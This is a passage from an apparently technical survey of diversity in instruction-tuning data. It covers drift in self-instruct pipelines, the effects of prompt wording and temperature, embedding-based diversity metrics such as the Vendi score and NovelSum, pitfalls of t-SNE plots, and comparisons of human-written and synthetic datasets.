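A chain that starts at the prior therefore stays there. Under mild conditions, a chain that starts anywhere else drifts towards the prior, and the original data lose their influence. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a proof that language models that learn from their own output amplify their biases in this way, provided that learning from examples in a prompt approximates Bayesian inference. In self-instruct, the prior would be the tasks that the teacher tends to write anyway.

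But Self-Instruct limits this feedback, because people wrote six of the eight examples in every prompt. Suppose 5% of the seeds are poems, and GPT-3's output always has a share of poems three percentage points higher than its examples do. With seeds alone, 8% of the output would be poems. With two generated examples in each prompt, the share would settle at 9%. If all eight examples were generated, it would keep rising by three points a round. On these assumptions, anchoring the output to the seeds also prevents most of the drift. Alpaca never puts generated tasks back into its prompts, so its data can't have drifted this way.

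Reusing a model's earlier outputs in the prompt can even widen the range of what it writes if the prompt also includes a request for something different, though Self-Instruct's prompt has no such request. *Iceberg* (2025) describes a model that kept writing the same Q-learning program whenever the topic was reinforcement learning. When the developers showed the model its earlier programs and asked for a significantly different one, it switched to other algorithms.

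In *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026), researchers generated command-line tasks in 15 rounds, building each round from the tasks accepted in the previous one. The share of tasks descended from the "build and compile" seeds fell from 23.3% at the start to 17.0% at the end, so that theme did not take over. However, the researchers capped how many seeds of one kind could enter a round. They also counted each task under the category of its original ancestor, so tasks within a category could have grown more alike without changing these figures.

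### Prompt wording and temperature

Every Self-Instruct prompt for new instructions opens with the same line and presents the same kind of numbered list. A prompt's wording can strongly affect how varied the answers are. Jang and colleagues put five open-ended survey questions to four tuned models and found that rewording the questions from call to call increased the variety of answers as much as multiplying the number of equally likely answers by 2.7. Changing only spaces, punctuation and similar details made almost no difference.

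The markers that separate the turns of a chat also narrow the output. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same instructions with and without these markers. Output was less varied with the markers in 41 of 45 comparisons. When asked for random news 1,024 times, one model wrote mostly about science with the markers and about many subjects without them. GPT-3 had no such markers, so this result applies to later pipelines that use chat models.

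Sampling settings also narrow GPT-3's choice of words. Wang and colleagues generated instructions at a temperature of 0.7, and any temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. They also limited GPT-3 to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches half. Together, these settings can leave GPT-3 a single choice. Suppose "Write" has a 48% chance of starting a task, "Give" 32% and "Compose" 20%. At a temperature of 0.7, these become 54%, 30% and 16%. "Write" now makes up more than half, so GPT-3 has to start with it. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for words GPT-3 had already used, which should make the tasks in one list more varied but can't affect the next call.

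Raising the temperature doesn't necessarily make a model generate new tasks. On some of the tasks set by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o gave its first choice such a high probability that a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, far above OpenAI's limit of 2. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that tuning the temperature made the wording of generated data more varied but did not reliably make it more useful for training.

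### Evidence of variety

Most of the instructions GPT-3 generated overlap little with any seed instruction, which is evidence against simple copying. But an instruction can differ from every seed and still resemble many other generated instructions.

Texts can also start alike and then diverge. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, trained a small Qwen model to write school maths problems from four real examples at a time. The model began 28% of its problems with "A bakery", 10% with "A bakery makes" and 1.25% with "A bakery makes cupcakes". They take this decline as evidence that the model had not collapsed onto a few outputs, and attribute the shared openings to patterns in the examples and to what the model had memorised.

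More than a quarter of the problems are about bakeries, so the dataset is clustered by subject even though the problems are not copies. Problems that differ in wording may also require the same calculation.

### What people add, and where they bunch

A nurse and a landlord will think of different tasks because they have different problems to solve, whereas a second call to the same model draws on the same probabilities as the first. This difference holds even though each person's ideas for tasks may well be narrower than GPT-4o's. Lingo and Chhajer likewise attribute the diversity of human crowds to differences between the people in them.

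Giving a model different personas is a poor substitute for the variety among real people, at least on the opinion surveys that Jang and colleagues used. They put each question to the same persona 50 times, and in 57% of cases the answer never changed. Matching the personas to the survey's respondents by age, sex, race, education, income and party didn't bring the results any closer to the respondents' answers.

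People can also draw on their own knowledge to write questions that a pipeline may not generate. *SearchInstruct* (2025) had experts write seed questions in their own fields, emphasising questions that involve abstract reasoning and personal judgement, which are hard to generate from documents.

Generated and human-written instructions also differ in style. According to *Seed-Coder* (2025), which describes a family of coding models, generated ones tend to be complete and well structured, while real requests are more casual and varied. *Seed-Coder* gives no measurements to support this observation. *EPSVec* (2026) has firmer evidence from film reviews. Reviews written by tuned models had far fewer distinct openings than real ones. They were also easier for a classifier to label as positive or negative, because people more often mix praise and complaint.

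Human-written instructions bunch together for different reasons, one of which is that some tasks are popular. Researchers tend to write instructions for standard language-processing tasks, and chatbot users also favor certain kinds of request. About three-quarters of the stories that Hamilton and Mimno found in OLMo 3's later training data came from WildChat or datasets derived from it, and fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons was prominent among them.

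Guidelines for human writers can also make instructions bunch together. Everyone who wrote for Dolly chose from the same eight categories, and the experts behind *SearchInstruct* worked from one list of subtopics. Some of those experts had a chatbot suggest the subtopics, which brings back the topics a model tends to produce. However, a good list may also lead people to subjects they would otherwise have missed.

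The number of contributors can also be misleading. If each person writes a share $s_i$ of a dataset, the effective number of authors is $1/\sum_i s_i^2$, which equals the head count only when everyone writes the same amount. As a hypothetical example, if 100 of OpenAssistant's 13,500 volunteers had written half its messages, the effective number would be about 400. This number doesn't measure the range of topics, since a prolific volunteer may have wide interests. But 400 volunteers, most of them probably young men who like chatbots, are likely to leave out many things other people would ask.

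## Measuring the diversity of an instruction dataset

Most researchers measure the diversity of an instruction dataset from its texts, because the number of people who wrote them reveals little about the range of instructions. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) divide diversity into variety (how many kinds of text there are), balance (how evenly the texts are spread over those kinds) and disparity (how different the kinds are). A dataset with 50 kinds of task has poor balance if 90% of its instructions ask for poems, and poor disparity if each kind of task is to write a different type of poem.

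Every common diversity metric misses something. In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) built some datasets of 10,000 texts by repeating a few texts many times. These datasets are useful test cases because any sensible metric should give them low scores.

### Vocabulary

The type-token ratio (TTR) is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, so its ratio is 0.8. For a dataset of $N$ texts, Yang and colleagues take the average:

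$$\text{TTR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{different words in } x_i}{\text{all words in } x_i}$$

Long texts score lower because words like "the" keep coming back, so they computed the ratio on 30 random tokens from each text. A related metric, vocd-D, measures the ratio on samples of several sizes $k$ and finds the number $D$ that best fits the curve

$$\text{TTR}_k = \frac{D}{k}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2k}{D}}-1\right)$$

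A higher $D$ means a richer vocabulary. But both metrics are computed on one text at a time, so they don't measure repetition between texts. Datasets made of a single text repeated 10,000 times had an average TTR of 0.887, while random samples of 10,000 different texts averaged 0.870. The repeated-text datasets also scored higher on vocd-D.

Self-BLEU does compare texts with each other. It is based on BLEU, a score from machine translation that rises with the share of a text's words and short phrases that also occur in some reference texts. Here the references for each text are all the other texts in the dataset $X$:

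$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{BLEU}(x_i,\; X \text{ without } x_i)$$

*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports Self-BLEU on a scale from 0 to 100, where a lower score means more variety. Like the ROUGE-L filter, Self-BLEU misses paraphrases and finds more matches as a dataset grows.

### Distances between texts

Embeddings get around the problem of wording. The most popular metric based on them is the mean pairwise distance, which averages the cosine distance $d$ over every pair of texts:

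$$\text{mean distance} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(x_i,x_j)$$

Two instruction sets can have the same mean pairwise distance even if one covers fewer tasks. Suppose set A contains six instructions for three tasks: two requests for a poem about autumn, two for a lentil soup recipe and two for help with a tax return. Requests for the same task are near-duplicates, at a distance of 0.05, and requests for different tasks are 0.90 apart. Set B contains six unrelated instructions, each 0.73 from all the others. Of the 15 pairs in set A, three are close and twelve are distant, so the mean distance is (3 × 0.05 + 12 × 0.90)/15 = 0.73, the same as in set B.

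The problem gets worse in large datasets, where close pairs are a tiny fraction of all pairs. When Yang and colleagues repeated 100 texts 100 times each, the mean distance was 0.634, the same as for 10,000 different texts. Two texts picked at random from the repetitive dataset are copies only about 1% of the time.

The nearest-neighbour distance uses only the closest match for each text:

$$\text{nearest-neighbour distance} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j\neq i} d(x_i,x_j)$$

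This gives 0.05 for set A and 0.73 for set B. Set A would still score 0.05 if its three pairs were only 0.10 apart, because only the closest neighbour counts. The measure also can't distinguish mild from severe repetition. A dataset of 5,000 texts used twice each scored practically zero, as did one of 50 texts used 200 times each.

A compromise is to add up the lengths of the links in the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the texts. Set A has three links of 0.05 and two of 0.90, for a total of 1.95. Set B has five links of 0.73, for a total of 3.65. The total reflects both near-duplicates and the distances between groups.

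### Groups and coverage

K-means is an algorithm that sorts embeddings into $K$ groups, each made up of the texts closest to one of $K$ centres. If a share $p_k$ of the dataset falls into group $k$, the partition entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Yang and colleagues sorted their source collection of about 396,000 texts into 1,000 groups, so a dataset spread evenly across them would have an entropy of $\log_2 1000$, or 9.97. An entropy of $H$ is equivalent to an even spread over $2^H$ groups. Random samples scored 9.80, equivalent to about 890 groups. Samples of the texts with the greatest total distance from the others scored 6.52, equivalent to about 92 groups, because the most unusual texts are concentrated in a small part of the collection.

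Entropy measures how evenly texts are spread across groups, but does not measure repetition within them. The dataset of 5,000 texts used twice each scored 9.72, barely less than a random sample. The score also depends on $K$, the number of groups. If K-means sorted set A into three groups of two texts each, the set would get the highest possible score.

Two related metrics measure spread. Cluster inertia adds up the squared distances from each text's embedding $e_i$ to the centre $\mu_k$ of its group $C_k$. Radius is the geometric mean of the standard deviations $\sigma_h$ of the embeddings along each of their $H$ dimensions:

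$$\text{inertia} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{x_i \in C_k}\lVert e_i-\mu_k\rVert^2, \qquad \text{radius} = \Big(\prod_{h=1}^{H}\sigma_h\Big)^{1/H}$$

Inertia is zero when a dataset has no more distinct texts than clusters. Repetition hardly affects radius, because duplicating every text leaves the spread unchanged.

Facility location measures how well a dataset represents a larger pool. The name comes from the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. For each text $y$ in the pool, it takes the cosine similarity $s$ to the closest text in the dataset:

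$$\text{FL}(X) = \sum_{y \in \text{pool}}\;\max_{x \in X}\, s(x,y)$$

Yang and colleagues write the formula with distances, but their scores behave like this version, in which higher is better. Adding a near-duplicate barely raises the score but doesn't lower it. The score also depends heavily on the choice of pool. If the pool has hardly any medical questions, a dataset without them will still score well.

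Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, propose a stricter comparison with a reference set. When the dataset and the reference set $y_1,\dots,y_N$ have the same size, their score is

$$D = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\kappa N}\,\min_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[d(x_i,y_{\pi(i)}) - \min_j d(x_i,y_j)\Big]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ matches each text with a different reference text, and $\kappa$ is the average distance within the reference set. Suppose the reference set has two poems and two maths problems, and the dataset has four poems. Each of the four poems is close to a reference poem, but one-to-one matching pairs two of them with maths problems, which lowers the score.

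This score can detect a lack of variety even when clustering methods find no distinct groups. Wang, Manole and colleagues had GPT-4.1 repeatedly rewrite a small share of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. K-means and two other clustering methods found no well-separated groups in the results, but the diversity score had a correlation of 0.973 with the accuracy of models trained on the seven datasets.

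### The Vendi score and the log-determinant

These metrics use all the similarities at once. Put them in an $N \times N$ matrix $S$, with $S_{ij} = 1 - d(x_i,x_j)$, and let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_N$ be the eigenvalues of $S/N$. They add up to 1 and can be read as the shares of the dataset that lie along independent directions. *The Vendi Score* (2022) defines the score as the exponential of their entropy:

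$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

The resulting Vendi score is an effective number of different texts, ranging from 1 if all are identical to $N$ if none have anything in common. For set A, the eigenvalues are 0.392, 0.292 twice and 0.008 three times, which gives a score of 3.3. For set B, they are 0.392 and 0.122 five times, which gives a score of 5.2.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi Score to a family of scores, in which the score of order $q$ is $(\sum_i \lambda_i^q)^{1/(1-q)}$. A lower $q$ gives rare kinds of text more weight. The order of 0.5 that Yang and colleagues used would raise the scores to 3.9 and 5.6.

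A Vendi score means little unless the reader knows which embedding network produced it. If another network placed the six texts of set B half as far apart, their score would fall from 5.2 to 3.0.

The log-determinant is the logarithm of the determinant of $S$, which equals the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues of $S$. It measures the volume that the embeddings span, and near-duplicates reduce that volume. A single exact duplicate makes the log-determinant minus infinity, so all the datasets with repeats got the same score, whether they had 10 different texts or 5,000.

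| Metric | Set A (three near-duplicate pairs) | Set B (six unrelated texts) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Length of minimum spanning tree | 1.95 | 3.65 |
| Vendi score | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Log-determinant | −7.0 | −0.7 |

### Tags from a language model

Another approach is to ask a language model what each instruction is about. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, describe a method called InsTag, in which a model gives each instruction several tags for things such as its topic and intent, and an algorithm then merges tags that mean the same. The diversity of the dataset is the number of different tags:

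$$\text{tag diversity} = \Big|\bigcup_{i=1}^{N}\text{tags}(x_i)\Big|$$

The request for a poem about tax law, which the ROUGE-L filter would reject, might get the tags "poetry" and "tax law", and "tax law" would count as new. People can also read a list of tags to see what the dataset is missing, which they can't learn from a Vendi score of 1,700.

The number of distinct tags doesn't show how evenly they are distributed, because a tag that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs 5,000 times. The number also depends on how specific the model's tags are. If the model tags every programming request "coding", requests for a thousand different programs add only one tag to the count.

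None of these metrics measures quality. A string of random letters would be far from every real instruction and would raise most of the scores.

### What a t-SNE plot shows

Researchers often display embeddings as a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional map that places similar texts close together. These plots tend to show clearly separated groups of points, but such groups do not prove that the dataset is clustered.

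For each text $i$, t-SNE converts the distances to the other texts into probabilities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert e_j-e_i\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(-\lVert e_k-e_i\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

The algorithm sets the scale $\sigma_i$ separately for each text, so that every text has about the same effective number of neighbours. It then gives each text a point on the plane, computes a second set of probabilities from the distances between those points, and moves the points until the two sets match as closely as possible. The plot therefore shows which texts are closer to a given text than others, but not how much closer.

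*An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (2018) proves that, under standard assumptions, well-separated clusters appear as islands in the plot. But islands don't prove that the clusters are well separated. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that for any clustered dataset there is another with almost no separation that yields exactly the same plots. This is because adding a constant to all the squared distances multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction in t-SNE's similarity formula by the same factor, which cancels out.

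t-SNE can draw the same three tight pairs for set A and for six texts that are hardly clustered. In those six texts, the members of each pair are 0.720 apart and all other distances are 0.732, so they are nearly the same as set B.

A better test uses the original distances. The silhouette score compares a text's average distance $a$ to its own group with its average distance $b$ to the nearest other group:

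$$\text{silhouette} = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The score is close to 1 for clear clusters and close to 0 when the groups barely differ. Set A scores 0.94 and its double scores 0.02.

Bergam and colleagues also built a double of a real dataset of 2,638 cells, so the problem also occurs with real data. In another test, they took 200 points that were all equally far apart and changed the squared distances by about 1%, which produced completely different plots. They note that the points in many high-dimensional datasets are also nearly equally far apart. t-SNE can also place distant outliers inside a cluster, and *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) gives examples of real clusters that t-SNE fails to show. A plot is a good way to find groups worth reading, but evidence that the data is clustered has to come from elsewhere.

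### Testing the metrics by training models

Yang and colleagues tested which of 11 existing diversity metrics predict how well a fine-tuned model performs. They used 53 datasets of 10,000 examples each, most of which came from a pool of WizardLM, UltraChat and ShareGPT data.

They used seven ways of choosing examples:

- random selection
- the examples with the greatest total distance from all the others ("farthest")
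- K-center-greedy, which keeps adding the example farthest from those already chosen
- a filter that adds random examples unless they are too similar to a chosen one
- equal numbers from each K-means group
- QDIT, which adds whichever example most improves facility location
- deliberate repetition of between 1 and 5,000 examples

The last method produced 24 of the datasets. Five others were random samples, each from a single source such as Alpaca or Dolly. Yang and colleagues did not filter examples for quality, so the datasets from the pool should differ mainly in diversity.

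They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each dataset and had GPT-4 grade the models' answers on two benchmarks. MT-Bench uses multi-turn conversations. AlpacaEval uses single questions and measures how often the judge prefers the model's answer to one from text-davinci-003, with a correction for length. They converted each benchmark score to standard deviations from the mean and added the two. For each metric, they averaged its Pearson correlation with this total, which measures how well the points fit a straight line, and its Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings. They also repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 datasets.

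| Metric | Correlation, Llama 3 8B | Correlation, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| NovelSum (their own) | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Partition entropy | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Radius | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Cluster inertia | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Pairwise distance, Euclidean | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Vendi score (order 0.5) | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Facility location | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Pairwise distance, cosine | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.70 | 0.67 |
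| Log-determinant | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Type-token ratio | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| vocd-D | −0.30 | −0.31 |

The vocabulary metrics failed because good and bad datasets used similarly rich language. The other metrics tended to favor datasets chosen by a principle similar to their own. Entropy and facility location underrated the "farthest" and K-center-greedy datasets, which leave much of the pool uncovered. The "farthest" datasets had a low entropy of 6.52 but trained models about as well as random samples did. Distance-based metrics, by contrast, underrated QDIT and K-means, which take many examples from crowded regions, and overrated K-center-greedy and the similarity filter. Deliberate repeats also distorted their scores, as described above.

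### How NovelSum works

NovelSum is designed to combine both kinds of information. The sum of the distances from an example $x_i$ to all the others has the same flaw as the mean distance, since a near-duplicate barely changes a total taken over thousands of distant examples. Yang and colleagues therefore divide each distance by its rank, so the nearest neighbour counts in full, the second nearest counts half, the third a third, and so on.

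For each text in set A, this gives 0.05 + 0.90 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5), or about 1.21. For each text in set B, it gives 0.73 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5), or about 1.67. The unweighted totals were both 3.65, so adding the weights is enough to distinguish the two sets.

The other change concerns crowded regions. Yang and colleagues argue that two maths or coding problems can have similar embeddings and still teach a model different things, so a small distance should count for more there. They estimate the density around an example from its distances to its ten nearest neighbours in the whole pool, $N_1(x_j)$ to $N_{10}(x_j)$:

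$$\sigma(x_j) = \frac{1}{\sum_{k=1}^{10} d(x_j, N_k(x_j))}$$

If $r_{ij}$ is the rank of $x_j$ among the neighbours of $x_i$, the full metric is

$$\text{NovelSum}(X) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{1}{r_{ij}^{\,\alpha}}\;\sigma(x_j)^{\beta}\;d(x_i,x_j)$$

with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. Suppose ten neighbours at a distance of 0.1 surround one example, and ten at 0.4 surround another. Their densities are 1 and 0.25, and the square roots are 1 and 0.5, so a given distance to the first example counts twice as much.

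Most of the improvement comes from the rank weights. Without the density factor, the correlation on Llama is still 0.91. With the density factor but no rank weights, it is 0.55, lower than with plain cosine distance.

### Choosing data with NovelSum

A metric that predicts performance should also help to choose training data. Finding the set of 10,000 examples with the highest NovelSum is computationally infeasible, so Yang and colleagues devised NovelSelect, a greedy method that repeatedly adds the example with the highest weighted distance to those already chosen. Once the embeddings were ready, choosing 10,000 examples from 396,000 took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

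| Selection method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelSelect | 6.47 | 78.07 | 1.55 |
| K-means | 6.33 | 75.46 | 1.32 |
| K-center-greedy | 6.33 | 75.30 | 1.31 |
| QDIT | 6.21 | 75.91 | 1.25 |
| Random | 6.18 | 75.47 | 1.20 |
| Similarity filter | 6.17 | 72.57 | 1.05 |

NovelSelect did best on both benchmarks, but it beat random selection only modestly, by 0.29 points on MT-Bench's ten-point scale and 2.6 percentage points on AlpacaEval. These figures are averages of three runs, and Yang and colleagues report no margins of error. Random selection did better than one of the methods designed to increase diversity.

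### How far to trust the 0.97

Nearly half the datasets contained deliberate repeats, some of them extreme, which favors any metric that detects repetition. Ranking datasets that someone might actually use is a harder test. Yang and colleagues report average results for seven versions of the other selection methods, counting K-means with 100 groups and with 1,000 groups separately. Across these seven averages, NovelSum has a Pearson correlation of about 0.75 with performance, compared with about −0.15 for mean cosine distance. NovelSum is still much better, though seven averages are weak evidence.

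The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ also gave the highest correlation on Llama of all those tried, so the 0.97 may be somewhat inflated. The 0.90 on Qwen is a fairer test because it used the same values. Raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 1 would have cut the correlation on Qwen to 0.37.

The appendix and the main results give different scores for models trained on 100 examples used 100 times each. The appendix lists 0.05, well above the −0.98 it lists for models trained on 5,000 examples used twice each, but the main results give −1.35. Rows in the appendix may be out of order. If they aren't, these results count against NovelSum.

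The pool is a more serious limitation. About 80% of its examples, before filtering, came from WizardLM and UltraChat, in which language models wrote both the instructions and the responses, and ShareGPT's answers also came from chatbots. The study therefore mostly compares selections of model-written text, and can't establish that NovelSum would rank human and synthetic datasets correctly. The density factor is a particular worry because it gives extra weight to distances in crowded regions of the pool. A region may be crowded because it is rich in information, as Yang and colleagues assume, or because a teacher model kept writing the same task.

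They also removed examples shorter than 256 tokens, a limit well above Alpaca's average length. The judge was also a model, GPT-4, and it may be biased toward answers that resemble those of OpenAI's chatbots, which wrote much of the training data.

Su and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a metric can predict performance for reasons other than diversity. Yang and colleagues partly accept this by defining the diversity they want to measure as the kind that helps instruction tuning. Su and colleagues instead built datasets whose variety, balance and disparity they controlled, and checked whether 21 metrics ranked them correctly. Some datasets consisted of artificial points, and others of Wikipedia sentences sorted by topic.

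Graph Entropy, which summarises a network built from the embeddings, was the best metric on the Wikipedia sentences. Its average rank correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.85 for cluster inertia, 0.82 for nearest-neighbour distance and 0.77 for the Vendi score. Mean pairwise distance did so much worse that Su and colleagues advise against using it. No metric responded to only one of the three components. Su and colleagues did not test NovelSum, and Wikipedia sentences are not instructions, but the most popular metric performed poorly in both studies.

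### When the verdict changes

Which of two datasets measures as more diverse can depend on the network used to embed them. With embeddings from Llama 3 8B, Alpaca and Dolly have almost the same mean distance (0.605 and 0.603), but with those from Qwen 2.5 7B, Dolly's is clearly higher (0.221 against 0.189). Alpaca scores higher on NovelSum with both networks.

The embedding network also affects how well a metric predicts performance. When Yang and colleagues computed NovelSum with BERT, an older network, NovelSum's correlation with the Qwen models' results fell from 0.90 to 0.64. They got the best results when they computed the embeddings with the same model they fine-tuned. In tests by Su and colleagues, a network trained to recognise writing style was no use for measuring variety of meaning.

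Sample size can also reverse a ranking. Metrics that add up distances grow with the number of texts. Six near-duplicate pairs, spaced like those in set A, have a minimum spanning tree of length 4.80, compared with 3.65 for set B, which has no near-duplicates. Averaging the distances doesn't solve the problem, because nearest neighbours tend to get closer as texts are added.

The usual remedy is to compare random samples of equal size, but sampling hides near-duplicates. If each of 50,000 instructions has one near-copy at a distance of 0.05 and all the others are 0.90 away, only about one in five instructions in a random sample of 10,000 will still have its near-copy. The mean nearest-neighbour distance is about 0.73 in the sample, compared with 0.05 in the full dataset. Anyone looking for repetition should therefore search the whole dataset for each sampled instruction's nearest neighbour.

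Finally, it matters whether the metric covers the instructions or the responses. Yang and colleagues gave each example a single embedding, which combines the two. Li and colleagues varied them separately. They built datasets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples with more or less varied instructions or responses, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each. One of their measures of diversity was the number of different tokens, excluding very common and very rare ones. By this measure, at 10,000 examples, going from the least to the most varied instructions lowered the model's score by about 5.5 points out of 100, while doing the same with responses raised it by about 5.4.

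Of the metrics computed on instructions, Self-BLEU had the strongest correlation with performance, at 0.42. The researchers take this as support for varied instructions. But a higher Self-BLEU means more repetition, so unless they reversed the sign first, the better models were trained on instructions with more repeated wording. That would fit their result for tokens. For responses, the strongest correlation was with average length, at 0.73, which doesn't measure diversity. When they held length roughly constant, more varied tokens in the responses still correlated with better scores.

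## How diverse human and synthetic datasets turn out to be

User logs usually score as more diverse than early self-instruct datasets such as Alpaca. Dolly was also written by people, all employees of one company, but it does no better than Alpaca on some metrics. Some later synthetic datasets come very close to user logs. Most of these scores can only be compared with others from the same study.

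### Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant

*From Real to Synthetic* (2025) reports lexical diversity, or variety of vocabulary, for all three datasets and 12 others, using 10,000 random samples from each. Yang and colleagues measured Alpaca, Dolly, ShareGPT and WizardLM, but not OpenAssistant. WizardLM's instructions come from Evol-Instruct, which uses a model to rewrite existing instructions to make them more complex or more varied. *Diversify and Conquer* (2024) lists Alpaca and ShareGPT as the sources of WizardLM's instructions.

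In the table, the vocabulary scores come from *From Real to Synthetic* and the rest from Yang and colleagues. Higher always means more diverse.

| Dataset | Instructions by | Vocabulary | Mean distance (Llama) | Mean distance (Qwen) | NovelSum (Llama) | NovelSum (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | chatbot users | 86.58 | – | – | – | – |
| Dolly | company staff | 76.62 | 0.603 | 0.221 | 0.500 | 0.320 |
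| OpenAssistant | volunteers | 69.64 | – | – | – | – |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 64.08 | 0.605 | 0.189 | 0.572 | 0.336 |
| WizardLM | ChatGPT, rewriting | 60.19 | 0.578 | 0.211 | 0.591 | 0.349 |
| ShareGPT | chatbot users | 59.86 | 0.656 | 0.285 | 0.628 | 0.392 |

ShareGPT ranks last on vocabulary but first in every embedding column, since a dataset can cover many subjects in ordinary words. The order of Dolly and Alpaca depends on the measure. Dolly ranks below Alpaca on NovelSum but above it on vocabulary and, with both networks, on the Vendi score.

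Vocabulary diversity doesn't distinguish human datasets from synthetic ones very well. In *From Real to Synthetic*, the seven human datasets score 70.2 on average and the eight synthetic ones 64.1, but two user logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, differ by 27 points. Language may explain part of the difference between the two logs, since each additional language adds new words. According to *WildChat*, 53% of its turns are in English, compared with 78% in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The dataset introduced in *From Real to Synthetic* has the highest score among the synthetic ones, 77.2.

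By a different measure, OpenAssistant's second release and ShareGPT are more diverse than both Alpaca and Dolly. In *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) calculated a gradient for each example, the direction in which training on it would push the weights of Llama 7B. Two examples count as similar if they would push the weights the same way, whatever they are about. The score is the average amount by which a dataset's log-determinant falls short of that of random points on a sphere.

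This score had a correlation of −0.85 with how often GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned model's answers (a lower score means more diversity). Embeddings of the instructions alone were not a useful predictor. However, the gradients depend on the responses, and taking responses from a more capable model raised the measured diversity. Length may also affect the score, because responses in OpenAssistant and ShareGPT are much longer than those in Alpaca and Dolly.

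### Counting tags

In *#InsTag*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT tag the instructions in 17 datasets and scored each dataset by the share of all 6,587 tags it contained. ShareGPT and UltraChat both scored well, although ChatGPT wrote both sides of every UltraChat conversation. These two datasets and the two halves of WizardLM, one derived from Alpaca and the other from ShareGPT, also contained the largest shares of the other datasets' tags.

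Size affects these counts because Lu and colleagues did not cut the datasets to equal length. Alpaca, for example, has more than three times as many examples as Dolly in which a tag could appear. But size is not the only factor, since a selection of only 8,000 ShareGPT conversations also had high tag diversity. The counts also level off quickly. A random sample of 6,000 of the 306,044 examples in the four broadest datasets contained 71.9% of their tags.

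The tag list may understate the diversity of human data. ChatGPT produced more than 100,000 tags, and Lu and colleagues dropped those that occurred fewer than 20 times, which left 8,541 to merge. Many of the rare tags were only variants of common ones, but this filter would also remove a tag for something that only a few nurses had asked about.

The study also counted tags per instruction as a measure of complexity. The half of WizardLM that came from Alpaca had more tags per instruction than Alpaca, so the rewriting added demands to each request.

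### The WebR comparison

The best-known evidence that synthetic data has caught up comes from Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction*. Their method, WebR, has a model turn web pages into instruction data. They took 10,000 instructions from each of seven datasets and computed the mean cosine distance between all pairs:

| Dataset | Mean distance | "Human effort" | Source of the instructions |
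|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.93 | high | users of two free chatbots |
| WebR-Pro | 0.93 | none | web pages and GPT-4o-mini |
| Magpie | 0.92 | none | Llama 3 70B, prompted with an empty chat template |
| WebR-Basic | 0.91 | none | web pages and Llama 3 70B |
| Evol-Instruct | 0.88 | low | ChatGPT's rewrites of existing instructions |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 0.87 | mid | a mixture of open datasets |
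| WebInstruct | 0.84 | none | questions that Llama 3 70B extracted from web pages |

The labels for human effort don't reliably show who wrote the instructions. Jiang and colleagues describe Evol-Instruct and OpenHermes as requiring human annotation, but ChatGPT wrote the final instructions in Evol-Instruct, and *From Real to Synthetic* classes both datasets as synthetic. The WebInstruct row is for a version that Jiang and colleagues rebuilt from their own web pages, so its score may not hold for the published dataset.

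People also wrote much of the text in the datasets in the "none" rows. In about two-thirds of WebR's examples, the instruction is a web page with a request to rewrite it placed before or after. If the embeddings cover the whole instruction, much of WebR-Pro's 0.93 comes from the variety of the web. WebInstruct also draws on web pages, but its low score shows that this isn't enough to make a dataset diverse.

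Magpie is therefore the most informative row, because its instructions came from a model without seeds or web pages and still scored only 0.01 below WildChat's. The true gap may be smaller, since WildChat's many languages could increase its average distance unless Jiang and colleagues removed them. But the table includes neither a crowd-sourced dataset nor Alpaca, so it compares model-written data with only one user log.

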